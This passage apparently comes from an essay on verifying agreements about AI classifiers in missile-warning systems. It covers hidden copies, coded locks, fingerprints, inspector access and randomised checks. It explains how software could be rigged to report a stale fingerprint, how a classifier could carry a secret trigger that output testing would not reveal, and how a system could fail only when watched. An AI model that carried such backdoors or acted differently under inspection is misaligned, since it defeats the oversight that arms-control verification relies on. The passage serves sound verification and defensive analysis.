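Certifying one classifier does not show that it is the only one. Warhead inspectors have the same problem, because they can confirm every declared warhead without learning whether the state has hidden others. Hidden software is even harder to find because a copy takes up no physical space. If the country had put a second, automatic system in one of 30 buildings, an inspector who searched three at random would have a 10 per cent chance of choosing the right building, and might still not recognise the system. Searching all 30 would expose much of the country's military network.

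Most research on verifying AI agreements offers limited help, because it deals with much larger systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on AI that uses thousands of advanced chips. They include security features built into the chips, separate devices that monitor them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower protection. Many of the technical tools do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. Even if they worked, a small missile-warning classifier could run on an ordinary computer that no chip register would include. The methods that rely on people carry over better, because someone has to install, connect and maintain a hidden system.

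Inspectors could also check the locks on the weapons. If a missile cannot launch without a code that only people hold, a hidden classifier cannot launch it, wherever the classifier is, so inspectors could examine a few locks instead of every computer in the country. The coded locks that the American Navy fitted in the 1990s work this way. Inspectors would still have to check that no machine has a copy of the code, and a lock on the missile would not stop software from ordering crews to a higher state of alert.

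Inspectors would also need to detect later changes to the software. A matching fingerprint shows that a file has not changed, but the computer being inspected calculates the fingerprint, and it could be rigged to report the old one while running new software. Inspectors could instead feed thousands of random tracks to both the working system and a sealed copy, and compare the results. That would catch ordinary changes but probably not a deliberate trick. If the new software behaved differently for only one track in a billion, a million random tests would have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, a co-inventor of zero-knowledge proofs, and colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant a secret trigger in a classifier that no practical test of its outputs would reveal.

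Honest updates would invalidate inspections more often than cheating would. If the country improves its classifier every six weeks and inspectors come every 26, the version they examined is in use for at most six of the 26 weeks between visits. Inspectors would do better to certify something that does not need to change, such as the switch in the warning centre. They would then learn more from a tamper-proof seal on the switch than from a fingerprint of the classifier.

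### Who would get access

The invented country's own experts could see the model, the training data and every error, but the rival would have the least reason to believe them because they work for the government whose honesty is in question. The rival's inspectors would have a strong motive to find a violation, but the country could not let them near the model. A neutral team could be given more access than the rival's inspectors and would be more credible to the rival than the country's experts, but both governments would have to agree that it was neutral.

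The IAEA has inspectors and long experience with confidential information, but its expertise is in nuclear material. Its member governments would have to give it a new role and hire people who understand both machine learning and missile warning, most of whom come from the armed forces or contractors of a few countries. However, inspectors could come from many more countries than they could for warheads, because warning software, unlike a warhead design, could not help a country without nuclear weapons to build them.

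Any inspector with deep access would become a target for spies. Suppose twelve people have seen the model, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of revealing something important. The chance of at least one leak is 11 per cent in the first year and 70 per cent over ten years. This is a strong argument for certifying the switch and the false-alarm test, because certifying them requires no copy of the model to leave the country and no inspector to study it.

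A mixed arrangement might satisfy both governments better than a single trusted body. National reviewers would examine the whole system and list, say, 40 checks that outsiders could safely watch. Neutral inspectors would choose five at random on the day and report only whether the system passed. If the country had rigged the system in a way that made it fail eight of the 40 checks when someone watched, the inspectors would have a 69 per cent chance of choosing at least one of those eight. Random selection would not help if the list left out the revealing checks, so the rival should help to write it. The country should be able to strike out any check that would expose a blind spot.

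No such body exists for missile warning, and good design alone would not create one. The Joint Data Exchange Center never opened, even though both governments had accepted its filter. A country could begin on its own with a national review and a hand-operated switch. Both would make its warning system safer even if foreign inspectors never came.
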